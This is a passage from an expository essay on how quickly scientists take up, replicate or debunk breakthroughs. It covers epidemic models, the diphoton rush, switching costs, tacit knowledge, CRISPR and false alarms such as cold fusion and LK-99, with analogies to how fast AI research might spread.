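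For example, suppose that citations to a paper usually fall below half their peak after its field has published 500,000 more papers. This takes ten years if the field publishes 50,000 papers a year, and five years if it publishes 100,000.

However, Johan Chu and James Evans argued in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021) that larger fields adopt new ideas more slowly. They found that when a field publishes a very large number of papers each year, citations go disproportionately to papers that are already well cited, and the list of most-cited papers hardly changes. New papers are unlikely to join the list, and those that do don't get there by gradually accumulating attention. Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers and reviewers lack the time to understand unfamiliar ideas, so they rely on well-known work.

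The two findings are compatible. In a big field, most new papers may get brief attention and then be forgotten, while a few old ones remain prominent. AI is now a very large field, so an AI breakthrough could face this competition for attention. However, a method that clearly raises a well-known performance score takes less careful reading to appreciate than a new theory does, so the evidence on crowded fields probably applies best to AI ideas whose benefits are not yet visible.

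### How whole subjects grow

Citations to one paper measure only part of a bandwagon, so some researchers count everyone who publishes on the subject. They often model the growth in that number as an epidemic, in which an idea spreads from one researcher to another.

In the simplest version, *N* is the number of researchers in the community. Of these, *S* might take up the subject but haven't yet, *I* are publishing on it, and the rest have moved on. The number publishing changes at the rate

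d*I*/d*t* = *βSI*/*N* − *γI*.

Here *β* is how many colleagues each active researcher would recruit per year if all the others were still available, and *γ* is the rate at which active researchers leave. At the start almost everyone is available, so *S*/*N* is close to 1 and the number of active researchers grows exponentially at the rate *β* − *γ*. Its doubling time is

*T* = ln 2 / (*β* − *γ*).

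The ratio *β*/*γ*, which epidemiologists call *R*₀, is the number of people each researcher recruits before leaving. If it is below 1, the subject dies out.

Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2005), in *The power of a good idea*, fitted models of this kind to the spread of Feynman diagrams, the drawings physicists use to organise calculations about particles. They counted the authors who used the diagrams by going page by page through the main physics journal in each of three countries. Their basic model also includes new recruits to the community and a second way of leaving it. For the United States from 1949 to 1954, the best fit has *β* = 0.534 a year and a combined leaving rate of 0.045, which gives an initial doubling time of 0.693 / 0.489, or 1.4 years. For Japan over the same period, *β* = 1.99 and the leaving rate is 0.040, so the number of users would have doubled in a little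 over four months.

Physicists in Japan and the Soviet Union were learning the same technique in the same period, so the difference in how it spread must come from the communities. Japanese physicists had already developed similar methods, and a new national organisation circulated informal reports on the diagrams. The technique began to spread later in the Soviet Union because the Cold War had cut physicists there off from the American originators.

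The doubling times are more reliable than some of the other estimates. When Bettencourt and colleagues averaged over many sets of parameters that fitted the data acceptably, the doubling times hardly changed, at about 15 months for the United States and four for Japan. But the estimate of *R*₀ for Japan fell from 50 to 17, and in a version of the model with a learning period the best fit was 150. *R*₀ depends heavily on how long people go on using the diagrams, which six years of data could not show.

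*Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields* (Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues, 2008) applied a fuller model to six subjects: cosmological inflation (a theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast), cosmic strings (hypothetical defects left over from the early universe), prions (infectious proteins), H5N1 bird flu, carbon nanotubes and quantum computing. The model adds a learning stage, lasting an average of 1/*κ* years, for people who have met the idea but have not yet published on it.

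| Subject | *β*, per year | Learning time (1/*κ*), years | Active time (1/*γ*), years | *R*₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | 13.4 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 64 |
| Cosmic strings | 4.5 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Prions | 0.7 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| H5N1 influenza | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 1.0 | 2.0 | 10 | 9.7 |
| Quantum computing | 3.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

The two purely theoretical subjects, inflation and cosmic strings, have the highest *β*. Bettencourt and colleagues point out that learning a pencil-and-paper technique is much easier than building a laboratory.

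Learning time has a large effect on growth. If nearly everyone is still available, the early growth rate *r* in the fuller model satisfies (*r* + *κ*)(*r* + *γ*) = *βκ*. With the fitted values for quantum computing, *r* is about 0.51 a year and the subject doubles in 16 months. With the same *β* and *γ*, the doubling time would be about three months if people could publish as soon as they met the idea, and four months if the learning time were one month instead of 2.4 years.

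Someone who already trains language models may need only days or weeks to try a new method for them, so research on it can grow much faster than research on these six subjects did. A new paradigm that required different skills would spread more slowly, because researchers would have to learn those skills first.

The number of papers grew faster than the number of authors in some subjects and more slowly in others. For each subject, new papers per year were proportional to new authors per year raised to a power, *α*. This power was 1.32 for carbon nanotubes, so twice as many new authors went with 2.5 times as many new papers. For prions it was 0.78, so twice as many new authors went with 1.7 times as many. In quantum computing it rose from 1.00 to 1.37 around 1994 and 1995, when new algorithms and experiments had given researchers more to work on. Researchers had written about quantum computing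 since the late 1960s, so its literature took off more than twenty years after it began.

The close fits are weaker evidence for contagion than they appear. The model has nine adjustable parameters, and the curves show cumulative author counts, which can only rise. Many formulas could fit such curves. The estimated *R*₀ values for inflation and cosmic strings differ by a factor of 25, even though the two subjects drew on similar communities and about 15 per cent of their combined authors published on both. The number of authors working on inflation also grew almost linearly for more than twenty years, without the usual exponential phase. Bettencourt and colleagues noted that the fit for this subject depends mainly on the supply of new researchers and very little on *β*.

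### When everyone hears at once

An epidemic takes time to build up because people have to meet someone who carries the infection. Particle physicists often all hear of a new result on the same day, and the literature on it then grows along a different curve from an epidemic's.

On 15 December 2015, teams from the two largest experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, presented a small excess of photon pairs with a combined energy of about 750 GeV (gigaelectronvolts), which might have been a sign of an unknown particle. Theorists started writing papers about it immediately. *Four-loop Neutrino Model Inspired by Diphoton Excess at 750 GeV* (2016) cites ten December papers whose serial numbers on the preprint server fall within a span of ninety, so they must have arrived almost together.

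One of the ten was by Mihailo Backović and two co-authors. Backović (2016), in *A Theory of Ambulance Chasing*, then turned the rush itself into a research subject. "Ambulance chasing" is particle physicists' name for a surge of papers about a striking result that nobody has confirmed. In the model, the number of new papers on day *t* varies at random around an average of *a*/*t*. Both the interest and the supply of untried ideas decline from the first day. The expected total after *T* days is

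*N*(*T*) = *a*(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*T*),

which grows more and more slowly but never quite stops. Backović added a second adjustable number, *b*, which rescales time and partly corrects for weekends and holidays. An alternative model has interest falling exponentially, so that the total levels off.

Both versions fitted nine surges reasonably well, including those that followed a false report in 2011 of neutrinos travelling faster than light and a mistaken claim in 2014 to have seen traces of cosmic inflation. The exponential version fitted the complete histories better, partly because papers dwindle after someone refutes a result. The 1/*t* version forecast better from early data.

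Backović used the first 50 days of the diphoton episode to forecast 271 papers by 1 June 2016, give or take 33, and 304 by 1 September, give or take 34, if no important news arrived in the meantime. The curve through those two forecasts puts the total at about 180 on day 50. That gives the following average rates:

| Period | New papers per week on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| First 50 days | about 25 |
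| February to May 2016 | about 5 |
| June to August 2016 | about 2.5 |

More than half of the papers forecast for the first eight and a half months had therefore appeared within seven weeks. Many theorists noticed the result and began working on it within days, steps that took months in superconductivity and years in cancer research. They could move quickly because they already knew the mathematics and needed no new equipment.

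Five of the nine surges ended up close to the same curve. Backović had no firm explanation but suspected the similarity reflects the limited number of particle physicists. If so, a community that already reacts within days can't produce many more papers just because a result is more exciting.

Like particle physicists, AI researchers share results through preprints, and many already have the skills needed to respond to a breakthrough. But a theorist could respond to the diphoton signal with a calculation, while an AI researcher usually has to run an experiment. The diphoton surge is therefore a much better guide to how fast AI researchers could start writing about a breakthrough than to how fast they could build on it.

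### Papers without progress, and discoveries without papers

In August 2016 the CERN experiments reported that the photon signal had disappeared as they collected more data. By then theorists had written hundreds of papers explaining it, enough that *Particle physics facing a pandemic* (2021) attributes a small peak in the yearly output of high-energy physics to the episode. The theorists may have learned something from this work, but there was no particle to explain. Measured by publications, the episode would still have counted as one of the fastest advances in the field.

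Some researchers use citation totals to estimate lumpiness, but that requires further assumptions about what a citation is worth. Papers will track human attention less closely as AI makes them easier to write.

Citations can also fail to show who is using an idea. In the early years of Feynman diagrams, many authors cited the original papers without using the diagrams, and by the early 1950s many others used the diagrams without citing those papers, so Bettencourt and colleagues had to read the journals page by page. Redner's data cover only citations from other *Physical Review* papers. For highly cited work in particle physics, these were 19 to 36 per cent of all citations.

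Citation databases are particularly misleading about recent years. Bornmann and Mutz examined the references of papers published in 2012 and found that the number of cited works dropped sharply from about 2010 onwards. This happened because papers tend to be cited most when they are around three years old, and the newest ones had not yet had time to collect citations. The same delay would make a very recent AI breakthrough look neglected in citation data, even if every major company were already working on it.

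A more serious problem is that people who study bandwagons usually start with discoveries that became famous, and a discovery is more likely to become famous if it attracted a crowd within months than if nobody followed it up. For example, of ten equally good ideas from twenty years ago, four might have attracted followers after one year and three after fifteen years, while three still have none. A study of only the first four would report a lag of one year, but the median for all ten is fifteen years.

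The larger statistical studies have a milder form of this bias. Reia and Fontanari included only papers with at least ten citations in their first five years, about a fifth of the papers the journals published in that period. Wang and colleagues used the same threshold in their main prediction test. Redner's list of major discoveries includes only papers with a low average citation age, so it contains only work that physicists took up fairly early. All six subjects in the 2008 epidemic study had grown large enough that researchers wanted to model them.

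The short lags from superconductivity and the diphoton episode therefore show how fast researchers can respond once they agree that a result matters, but they are much weaker evidence of how long the next important idea in AI might go unrecognised.

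## What lets researchers switch to a new subject, and what holds them back

A researcher who immediately sees why a discovery matters may still not work on it, because changing subject can be hard. The difficulty varies greatly. Theorists took up the diphoton signal within days, but most cancer researchers of the mid-1970s could not have studied oncogenes.

### A theory sold with its tools

Fujimura attributes the oncogene bandwagon to what she calls a package, which combined a theory of cancer with a standard set of laboratory techniques. Researchers could use the theory to choose which genes to study and to interpret the results, and the techniques to do the experiments.

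The techniques took years to become easy. At first, biologists had to separate pieces of DNA by size in a centrifuge, which took "golden hands". Such experiments became common only after companies sold equipment for electrophoresis, which sorts the pieces by drawing them through a gel with an electric field. Walter Gilbert, who won a Nobel Prize for a method of reading DNA sequences, had a student who had never sequenced anything try the method, and the student needed seven months to read about 1,000 bases (the letters of DNA). The first automatic machine for making short pieces of DNA appeared in 1981, and by 1984 biotechnology companies were using seven models that were more reliable. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, a leading centre for molecular biology, published a manual of step-by-step recipes in 1982.

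The self-sustaining bandwagon of 1984 came eleven years after the first recombinant DNA. For about the first seven of those years, an ordinary laboratory could not easily join in, because the techniques did not become routine until about 1980.

Oncogene researchers also gave their tools away, which made each recipient a potential supporter of their theory. One laboratory received so many requests for its probes (pieces of DNA that help locate a particular gene) that a technician worked full-time making and posting them. The laboratory eventually gave its stocks to a non-profit collection, which charged only for maintenance and shipping.

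The theory attracted people because they could adopt it without abandoning their existing interests. Its supporters said that the same class of genes could explain cancers caused by viruses, chemicals and radiation, so specialists in each could find a question to work on. For example, a senior scientist who studied how radiation makes cells cancerous sent a student to a nearby laboratory to learn the DNA techniques, then used them to investigate whether radiation damages these genes.

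Other researchers had less to give up. Tumour virologists had received heavy funding to look for viruses that cause human cancer, but critics complained that the work had produced little of use to patients. In 1980 the US National Cancer Institute broke up its virus programme, and many virologists moved to oncogenes. Funding also drew students. One professor told a graduate student, "There's the funding, go for it," and the student switched from immunology.

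Some of that money came from other subjects. The institute expected little or no growth in its budget, and its director said in 1983 that it had cut chemotherapy research by about 30 per cent over six years for scientific reasons.

Fujimura's evidence comes largely from interviews and watching people work, and it covers only one bandwagon, which succeeded. There may have been equally convenient packages that nobody wanted. She left open whether such packages matter as much in other fields.

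### The price of a small change of direction

Interviews can show why some researchers switched subjects, but not how much it would take to get the rest to switch. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) estimates this from grant applications, using the fact that the NIH runs two kinds of competition. In most competitions, scientists can propose almost any topic in health research. In others, called requests for applications, the NIH sets money aside for a topic it wants more people to study.

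If changing topic cost nothing, scientists would move to whichever competition offered the better return until the extra applicants had removed the difference. A difference that remains must therefore reflect a cost:

*c*₁ − *c*₂ = E[*w*₁] − E[*w*₂].

Here *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of entering the targeted and the open competition, and E[*w*₁] and E[*w*₂] are the grant money an applicant can expect from each, allowing for the chance of getting nothing. If the targeted competition offers an expected $130,000 and the open one $100,000, and scientists still don't move, moving must cost them the equivalent of about $30,000.

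To measure how far each scientist would have to move, Myers used software that compares the topics in two documents and gives more weight to rare topics they share. The main dataset paired roughly 140,000 potential applicants with the requests, making about 20 million pairs, and scientists applied in only about one in 1,800 of them.

Similarity to their earlier work mattered much more to scientists than money. A project one standard deviation closer to that work was as attractive as a fourfold increase in expected funding. The abstract of an early draft, reproduced in *The elasticity of science* (2018) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gives the equivalent as an extra $1 million a year.

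One standard deviation is a small distance, and an outsider might not see it as a change of subject. For a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys, it is roughly the difference between next testing a dengue vaccine and next testing a DNA vaccine against an HIV-like monkey virus, both in the same species.

The effect is also concentrated among the closest researchers. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity has about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. A call for work on a new topic therefore reaches a small group of people whose work was already close to it. This fits the superconductivity case, where many laboratories already had the furnaces and the skills.

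Equipment, specialised knowledge and preferences about what to study can all hold scientists back from switching subjects. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000. Established researchers can also be a barrier. Myers cites earlier work which found that after a prominent researcher died unexpectedly, scientists from neighbouring fields moved into that researcher's field.

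The figure probably overstates the cost of moving towards a breakthrough. NIH staff often use these requests to fill gaps in their portfolio, so scientists may find the topics unattractive for reasons other than the effort of switching, and some of the money may compensate for that. After a breakthrough, the new subject is attractive in itself. Myers also found that targeted grants may more than repay their extra cost because more productive scientists pursue them.

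### The pivot penalty and COVID-19

Researchers who do move may do worse work than they did before. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science*, measured how far scientists moved by comparing the journals cited in a new paper with the journals cited in the same person's earlier ones. If **x** and **y** list how often the new and old papers cite each journal, the size of the pivot is

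1 − (**x** · **y**) / (|**x**| |**y**|).

The pivot is 0 if a new paper cites the same mix of journals as the researcher's earlier work, and 1 if it cites none of the same journals. If a chemist has always cited journals A and B equally and now writes a paper that cites B and C equally, the pivot is 1 − 1/2, or 0.5.

Hill and colleagues found that a paper's impact, measured by citations, fell steeply the further scientists moved from their earlier work. This "pivot penalty" appeared in nearly every field and had grown over five decades. It remained substantial regardless of career stage, funding, or whether the scientists brought in new co-authors.

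Ordinary pivots are hard to interpret because scientists choose when to make them. They may change subject when their work is going badly, in which case their next papers might have done poorly anyway. The COVID-19 pandemic gave scientists a reason to move that was unrelated to how their own research was going. Hill and colleagues found that science shifted rapidly towards the virus and that researchers in all fields made large jumps from their previous work. The penalty for changing subject was severe here too, which makes it less likely that the whole effect comes from scientists whose work was already going badly. Scientists still chose whether to join, so the pandemic was not a perfect experiment.

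Myers's estimate implies that researchers would need a large grant to take up a slightly different topic in a normal year. Yet they took up a very different one when COVID-19 made the need urgent and the whole world was paying attention. A community can move into a subject very quickly and still be slow to improve on what specialists have already done. The messenger-RNA vaccines, for example, came from an idea first raised in the late 1980s, on which hundreds of scientists had worked for decades.

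In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous referee reviewed a later version of the study, which also covered inventors. The referee praised the data but suggested that the timing of rewards or changing preferences among journals might explain part of the penalty. The worry about timing is reasonable, because some important papers gain their citations late. The referee also questioned measuring distance by journals instead of fields, and thought the study had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough.

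Those benefits could be large even if the average pivot does badly. Suppose a hundred outsiders enter a field and ninety-nine write papers of no use to it, but one brings a technique that the specialists lacked. The field still moves faster because they came.

### Racing and quality

Researchers with the right skills may also do worse work if they hurry. A senior investigator complained to Fujimura that young scientists need data quickly to win grants and keep their jobs, so they take a small piece of a popular subject and avoid the fundamental problems.

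Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, two of the economists behind the pivot study, looked for this effect in structural biology, the study of the shapes of large molecules such as proteins. In *Race to the Bottom*, they reason that another month of work would improve a scientist's result but also give rivals another month to publish first. They predict that scientists will rush the more promising projects most, because those attract more rivals.

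Structural biology is a good field for testing the effects of competition because researchers deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, with standard measures of each structure's quality. Hill and Stein estimated how promising each project looked before anyone had done the work. The more promising projects faced more competition, and scientists finished them sooner but with lower quality. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, which suggests that competition caused it, rather than the important molecules simply being harder to study.

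A field may therefore have the least reliable evidence about its most exciting results at first. The false reports of superconductivity above 200 K in 1987 fit this pattern, although other groups soon checked them. When groups race to publish, the date of first publication also tends to be earlier than the date when a result became good enough to build on.

### When to join and when to wait

Even a researcher who could switch easily might prefer to wait for others to find out whether the new subject leads anywhere. *Research Waves* (Baccara, Levy and Razin, 2024) models this choice. In the model, many identical scientists can wait in a safe field or permanently join one of two new ones, A or B. At the start, everyone thinks A is more likely to be viable.

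A scientist's rewards depend on how promising others think the field is. If *p* is the current probability that the field is viable, *v* is the yearly reward in a viable field and *r* is the rate at which people discount future rewards, joining is worth *pv*/*r*. News about a field arrives at a rate *λ*, which rises as more people work in it.

The kind of news that can arrive determines the shape of the wave. In drug testing, the decisive news is usually bad. A severe side effect can end a project, so everyone becomes more confident with each month that passes without one. As long as there is no news, the probability changes at the rate

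d*p*/d*t* = *λp*(1 − *p*).

When researchers are trying to turn an idea into something that works, the decisive news is a success, and each month without one makes them less confident:

d*p*/d*t* = −*λp*(1 − *p*).

Suppose *p* starts at 50 per cent and *λ* is 1 a year. After a year without news, *p* rises to 73 per cent if only failures would be decisive, and falls to 27 per cent if only successes would be. If enough people join at the start to double *λ*, the figures are 88 and 12 per cent. A year without news is therefore stronger evidence when more people are working on the subject, which encourages others to join in the first case and discourages them in the second.

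If only failures are decisive, the model produces one bandwagon. The first scientists choose A, confidence in A rises, and more follow. Patient scientists join slowly at first and then faster. If A starts with a bigger advantage over B, the bandwagon begins earlier but grows more slowly and lasts longer. Nobody explores B unless bad news about A comes early enough.

If only successes are decisive, a group joins A immediately and everybody else waits. Confidence in A falls faster than confidence in B because more people are working on A. For example, if A starts at 60 per cent and B at 50, with *λ* equal to 1 for A and 0 for B, A falls behind after about five months. A second group may join B later, with a few more people following gradually. B never attracts more people than joined A at the start, and some scientists may wait forever. Scientists are more likely to explore both fields if there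 are more of them or they produce information more efficiently.

In the model, once a success shows everyone that a field is viable, the remaining scientists gain nothing by waiting, so they should all join at once. The Tokyo group's confirmation had much the same effect in superconductivity. Baccara and colleagues also mention Geoffrey Hinton, who kept working on neural networks long after most computer scientists had lost faith in them. Years of low interest in a field like that are weak evidence of how fast people would move after a clear success.

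The model also shows how career rules can change a wave:

| Incentive | If only failures are decisive | If only successes are decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Citations that reward early arrivals | The bandwagon into A speeds up | Scientists are less likely to explore both fields |
| A tenure deadline for choosing a field | The bandwagon into A speeds up | Patient scientists may explore both fields instead of waiting; impatient ones become less likely to |
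| Grants for a particular field | The whole bandwagon may switch to B | Well-designed grants can make exploring both more likely |

Baccara and colleagues did not fit their model to data, and two of its assumptions are clearly too strong. The model assumes that scientists are identical and that they never leave a subject once they join. In practice, those who already work on related subjects can join much more easily, and thousands left research on high-temperature superconductors when it declined.

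### Taking up AI methods

Scientists in other fields who start using AI face many of the same obstacles. *Drivers and Barriers of AI Adoption and Use in Scientific Research* (Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier, 2023) used publications from 1980 to 2020 to compare scientists who adopted AI with similar ones who did not. Adopters were more likely to have worked with computer scientists, AI experts or early-career researchers. They also tended to work at institutions with a history of AI research. Access to advanced computers was linked to adoption in only a few fields, including chemistry and medicine.

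Bianchini and colleagues think contacts help partly by passing on simple knowledge of what AI can do. A biologist who doesn't understand how a neural network learns can still realise that it could sort microscope images. They also cite a survey by the journal *Nature* in which 80 per cent of scientists who had tried AI named a lack of skills as an obstacle to using it more, while 35 per cent named a lack of computing resources.

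Only about half of the scientists who tried AI kept using it. Those whose first AI project included a very large number of computer scientists were less likely to use it again, probably because they had relied on their colleagues' skills without learning them. Much like the DNA techniques of 1977, AI software at that time worked well for the specialists who had developed it but not yet for everyone else.

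AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, removed much of this difficulty for that one task. Biologists can look up its predictions in a free public database without knowing how to train or run a model. General-purpose chatbots have since made many other uses of AI easier, so the survey and the publication data probably overstate today's barriers.

Easier tools do not necessarily lead researchers to new subjects. *Risky Business*, an article from the physics research foundation FQxI, describes a study by James Evans and colleagues of 41 million papers. Scientists who used AI published more than three times as many papers as those who didn't, but the tools favoured established fields over new ideas. AI may not account for the whole difference in output, because productive scientists may be quicker to adopt it.

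AI researchers can often switch subjects more easily than any of these groups. Shared code helps them in the way free probes and printed recipes helped cancer biologists, and a new way of training language models is, in Myers's terms, a very short move for someone who already trains them. A new paradigm would be a longer move, and the first newcomers would probably do weaker work. Even people with the right skills may be unable to switch if a method's benefits only appear in training runs they can't afford.

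## How soon others can repeat a result

Researchers who move into a subject usually begin by trying to repeat the result that drew them there. They need a description of what the discoverers did, suitable materials, and equipment that can produce and measure the effect. They also need skills, some of which are hard to put into words. A cook who has watched someone make puff pastry knows how cold the dough should feel, which the recipe may not mention. Sociologists call this tacit knowledge, an idea that the chemist Michael Polanyi introduced.

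### What a paper leaves out

In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how tacit knowledge of the TEA laser passed between laboratories. This laser makes powerful pulses of infrared light from carbon dioxide at ordinary atmospheric pressure. Earlier gas lasers had not worked above about half that pressure, because the electricity tended to jump through the gas as a spark instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory solved the problem in early 1968 but kept the work secret until early 1970. Most of the equipment was standard in laser laboratories, and the total cost was only £500 to £2,000.

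In the summer of 1971, about eighteen months after the announcement, seven British laboratories had built a TEA laser or were building one. Collins interviewed people at all seven, and later at five North American laboratories. Nobody he spoke to had managed to build the laser from written sources alone, though several laboratories had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. In four of the twelve main transfers of know-how he mapped, someone had spent a long period at another laboratory. Scientists who had all the details but had never built the laser could not pass the skill on.

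Some of this was deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always proves you have done something but never contains enough for anyone else to do it. Competing universities also answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing more.

But the builders themselves often didn't know which details mattered. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins says that people who had only a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had seen a working laser would have built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. One laboratory wrongly believed that it had to machine its electrodes very precisely, and could not manage it. Another filed them roughly to shape, and a third used lengths of aluminium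 banister rail. Collins estimated that sharing this information could have saved about six months and £2,000.

Someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days, so most of the delay in replicating it was time spent learning how. Secrecy delayed outsiders even longer, but it did not stop all of them. A British defence laboratory and a French one built the more advanced version no more than six months after the Canadians, which suggests that they did so while the Canadian work was still secret.

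Collins acknowledged that lasers are an unusually good place to look for tacit knowledge, because so much of the skill goes into visible hardware. But the delay can be far longer. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes Russian measurements of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating. Western physicists took twenty years to repeat them, at least partly because they lacked tacit knowledge.

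### CRISPR reaches human cells

Biologists repeated and extended the main discovery in gene editing much faster. CRISPR is part of bacteria's defence against viruses. In June 2012 Martin Jinek, Emmanuelle Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna and colleagues showed that one of its proteins, Cas9, would cut DNA in a test tube at a place they chose. They only had to supply a short piece of RNA that matched the target. It was not yet clear whether this would work in a human cell, where the DNA is packed inside a nucleus.

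About six months later, on 3 January 2013, groups led by Feng Zhang at the Broad Institute and George Church at Harvard reported that it did. By the end of that month, Doudna's group and Jin-Soo Kim's group in Seoul had published similar results. Four groups had therefore published within seven months, three of them independent of the original team.

Some of these groups had started before June. Zhang's group had been working on CRISPR since 2011, and in September 2012 a Lithuanian group led by Virginijus Šikšnys published its own evidence that Cas9 can be directed to cut chosen DNA sequences. When several groups are already close to a result, the gap between the first and second publications can be much shorter than the time a newcomer would need.

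The method was also easy to copy. With older editing tools, biologists had to engineer a new protein for each target. CRISPR needed only a new piece of RNA, which a laboratory could order from a supplier. Growing human cells and putting DNA into them were already routine. Zhang and Church deposited their DNA constructs with Addgene, a non-profit organisation that sends copies to other laboratories, much as cancer researchers had shared their probes in the 1980s. Biologists could check whether an edit had worked by reading the DNA at the target.

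The number of biomedical papers mentioning CRISPR rose from a little over 100 in 2012 to nearly 300 in 2013 and more than 1,000 in 2015.

### Three false alarms

Polywater began as a little-noticed Soviet result. In 1962 Nikolai Fedyakin reported strange properties in water condensed in very thin glass tubes. Boris Deryagin's laboratory in Moscow repeated and improved the experiment, taking great care to keep out impurities. According to The Skeptic's *Nothing but a Dirty Film?*, the group found that the liquid froze at −30 °C, boiled at 250 °C and was 15 times as viscous as ordinary water.

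Ackermann (2006), in *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature*, counted 55 publications on anomalous water from 1962 to 1968, and another 55 in 1969 alone. The early papers were in Russian, and few Western scientists paid attention until an American group seemed to confirm them. In June 1969, Ellis Lippincott of the University of Maryland and colleagues published measurements suggesting that the liquid was a new compound. Rothenberg (1970), in *Anomalous water*, reported that critics had since attacked the idea vigorously, with both experiments and theory.

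The critics were right, and by 1973 Deryagin himself agreed that impurities caused the strange properties (*Anomalous water*, Physics Today, 1973). His precautions had not been enough, and the samples were so small that they were hard to analyse. A photograph on a London South Bank University website shows droplets weighing less than a tenth of a microgram.

The electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced *cold fusion* at a press conference at the University of Utah on 23 March 1989. They said they had produced nuclear fusion on a tabletop by passing an electric current through heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen called deuterium, using a palladium electrode. *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2026) quotes the physicist David Goodstein, who wrote that the two men feared a competitor would publish first.

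Other scientists started work before they had a proper description. According to an account from Caltech, a first attempt there relied on a newspaper report that did not list everything in the liquid. The experimenters wrongly guessed that it contained perchloric acid, and they used cells far smaller than the originals. The head of the laboratory allowed one day for the project, but it lasted six weeks.

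On 10 April, 18 days after the press conference, groups at Texas A&M University and the Georgia Institute of Technology announced that they had confirmed parts of the claim. The Georgia group withdrew its result within days, after finding that heat had affected its neutron detector. Physics World describes many such announcements and retractions. It notes that chemists were attempting nuclear physics while physicists were attempting electrochemistry, which is a clear example of the pivot penalty.

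By June, failed attempts to reproduce cold fusion outnumbered successes, according to Physics Today's *Doubts grow as many attempts at cold fusion fail* (1989). In July, an expert panel set up for the US Department of Energy drafted a report that found the evidence unpersuasive (Los Angeles Times' *Advisers Urge Halting Federal 'Cold Fusion' Research*). The panel visited six laboratories and studied more than a hundred papers and messages before delivering its final report on 8 November, seven and a half months after the announcement.

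*LK-99* went through the same stages in less than a month. On 22 July 2023 Sukbae Lee, Ji-Hoon Kim and colleagues posted two papers claiming that this compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen was a superconductor at room temperature and ordinary pressure. The papers included a recipe with cheap ingredients, so dozens of groups could try it. But the recipe left out how the temperature should change at each step and that the material melts at 925 °C (Harris (2023), in *‘Room-temperature superconductor’ LK-99 fails replication tests*).

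On 31 July a group at India's National Physical Laboratory reported a failed attempt. A day later a video from a Chinese university appeared to show a tiny flake of LK-99 partly levitating, and a prediction market briefly put the chance of a successful replication at 60 per cent. Garisto, writing in *Nature* that August, described how the evidence then fell apart:

- On 7 August a team at Peking University found that its own samples half-levitated because they were weakly magnetic, as iron filings would.
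- On 8 August a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences compared two samples, one with 5 per cent copper sulphide and one with 70 per cent. Only the second showed the sharp drop in resistance that had suggested superconductivity.
- On 14 August a team at a Max Planck Institute in Stuttgart reported pure crystals of LK-99. They were transparent, purple and electrically insulating.

Prashant Jain, a chemist who specialises in copper sulphide, had recognised the temperature of the drop, 104.8 °C, as soon as he saw it, because copper sulphide changes structure at about that temperature. The crowd helped here by bringing in someone who knew something the discoverers didn't.

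Some researchers kept working on the material until at least 2026. Habamahoro, Bontke and colleagues (2023), in *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99*, reproduced every electrical and magnetic oddity in the original papers and traced them all to copper sulphide. A group can therefore fully replicate the measurements and still refute the discovery. *Glassy magnetic freezing of interacting clusters in LK-99-family materials* (2026) examined a signal at lower temperatures that looked like a superconductor expelling a magnetic field, and found that it had a magnetic cause, again connected with a copper sulphide impurity.

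### Why the size of the rush says little

The table sets the false alarms beside two real breakthroughs.

| Case | First report | First prominent claim of confirmation | Peak of papers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polywater | 1962 | June 1969, 7 years later | 132 in 1970 | Deryagin concedes by 1973 |
| Cold fusion | March 1989 | April 1989, 18 days later | 320 in 1990 | US panel unpersuaded, July and November 1989 |
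| LK-99 | July 2023 | August 2023, 10 days later | Most early replication reports in August 2023 | Explained by impurities, mid-August 2023 |
| High-temperature superconductors | September 1986 | December 1986, 3 months later | About 8,500 in 1990 (all superconductivity) | Real |
| CRISPR gene editing | June 2012 | January 2013, 6 months later | Still growing in 2015 | Real |

Groups claimed to have confirmed cold fusion and LK-99 within three weeks, much sooner than either real breakthrough was confirmed. Both claims were famous from the start, and a group that rushes to be first has less time for control experiments, so very early confirmations deserve extra suspicion.

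Paper counts would not have helped to tell cold fusion from a real breakthrough either. Ackermann found 246 publications on cold fusion in 1989, in little more than nine months. That is close to the number of papers on CRISPR in all of 2013, the year it became a working tool for human cells. Cold fusion publications rose to 320 in 1990, after the expert panel had reported. Journals publish slowly, and many papers on a doubtful result are attempts to disprove it or explain what went wrong, so output can keep rising after most scientists have made up their minds.

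Ackermann looked for features that distinguish failed bandwagons from ordinary science and found four in both polywater and cold fusion: a few founding papers, a rapid influx and departure of authors, contributions from several disciplines, and a steep rise and fall in publications. However, Ackermann compared them with the scientific literature in general, not with bandwagons that turned out to be right. An earlier study that Ackermann cites found similarly rapid growth in the first two years of research on pulsars, which are real, so failed and successful bandwagons can look the same until the decline begins.

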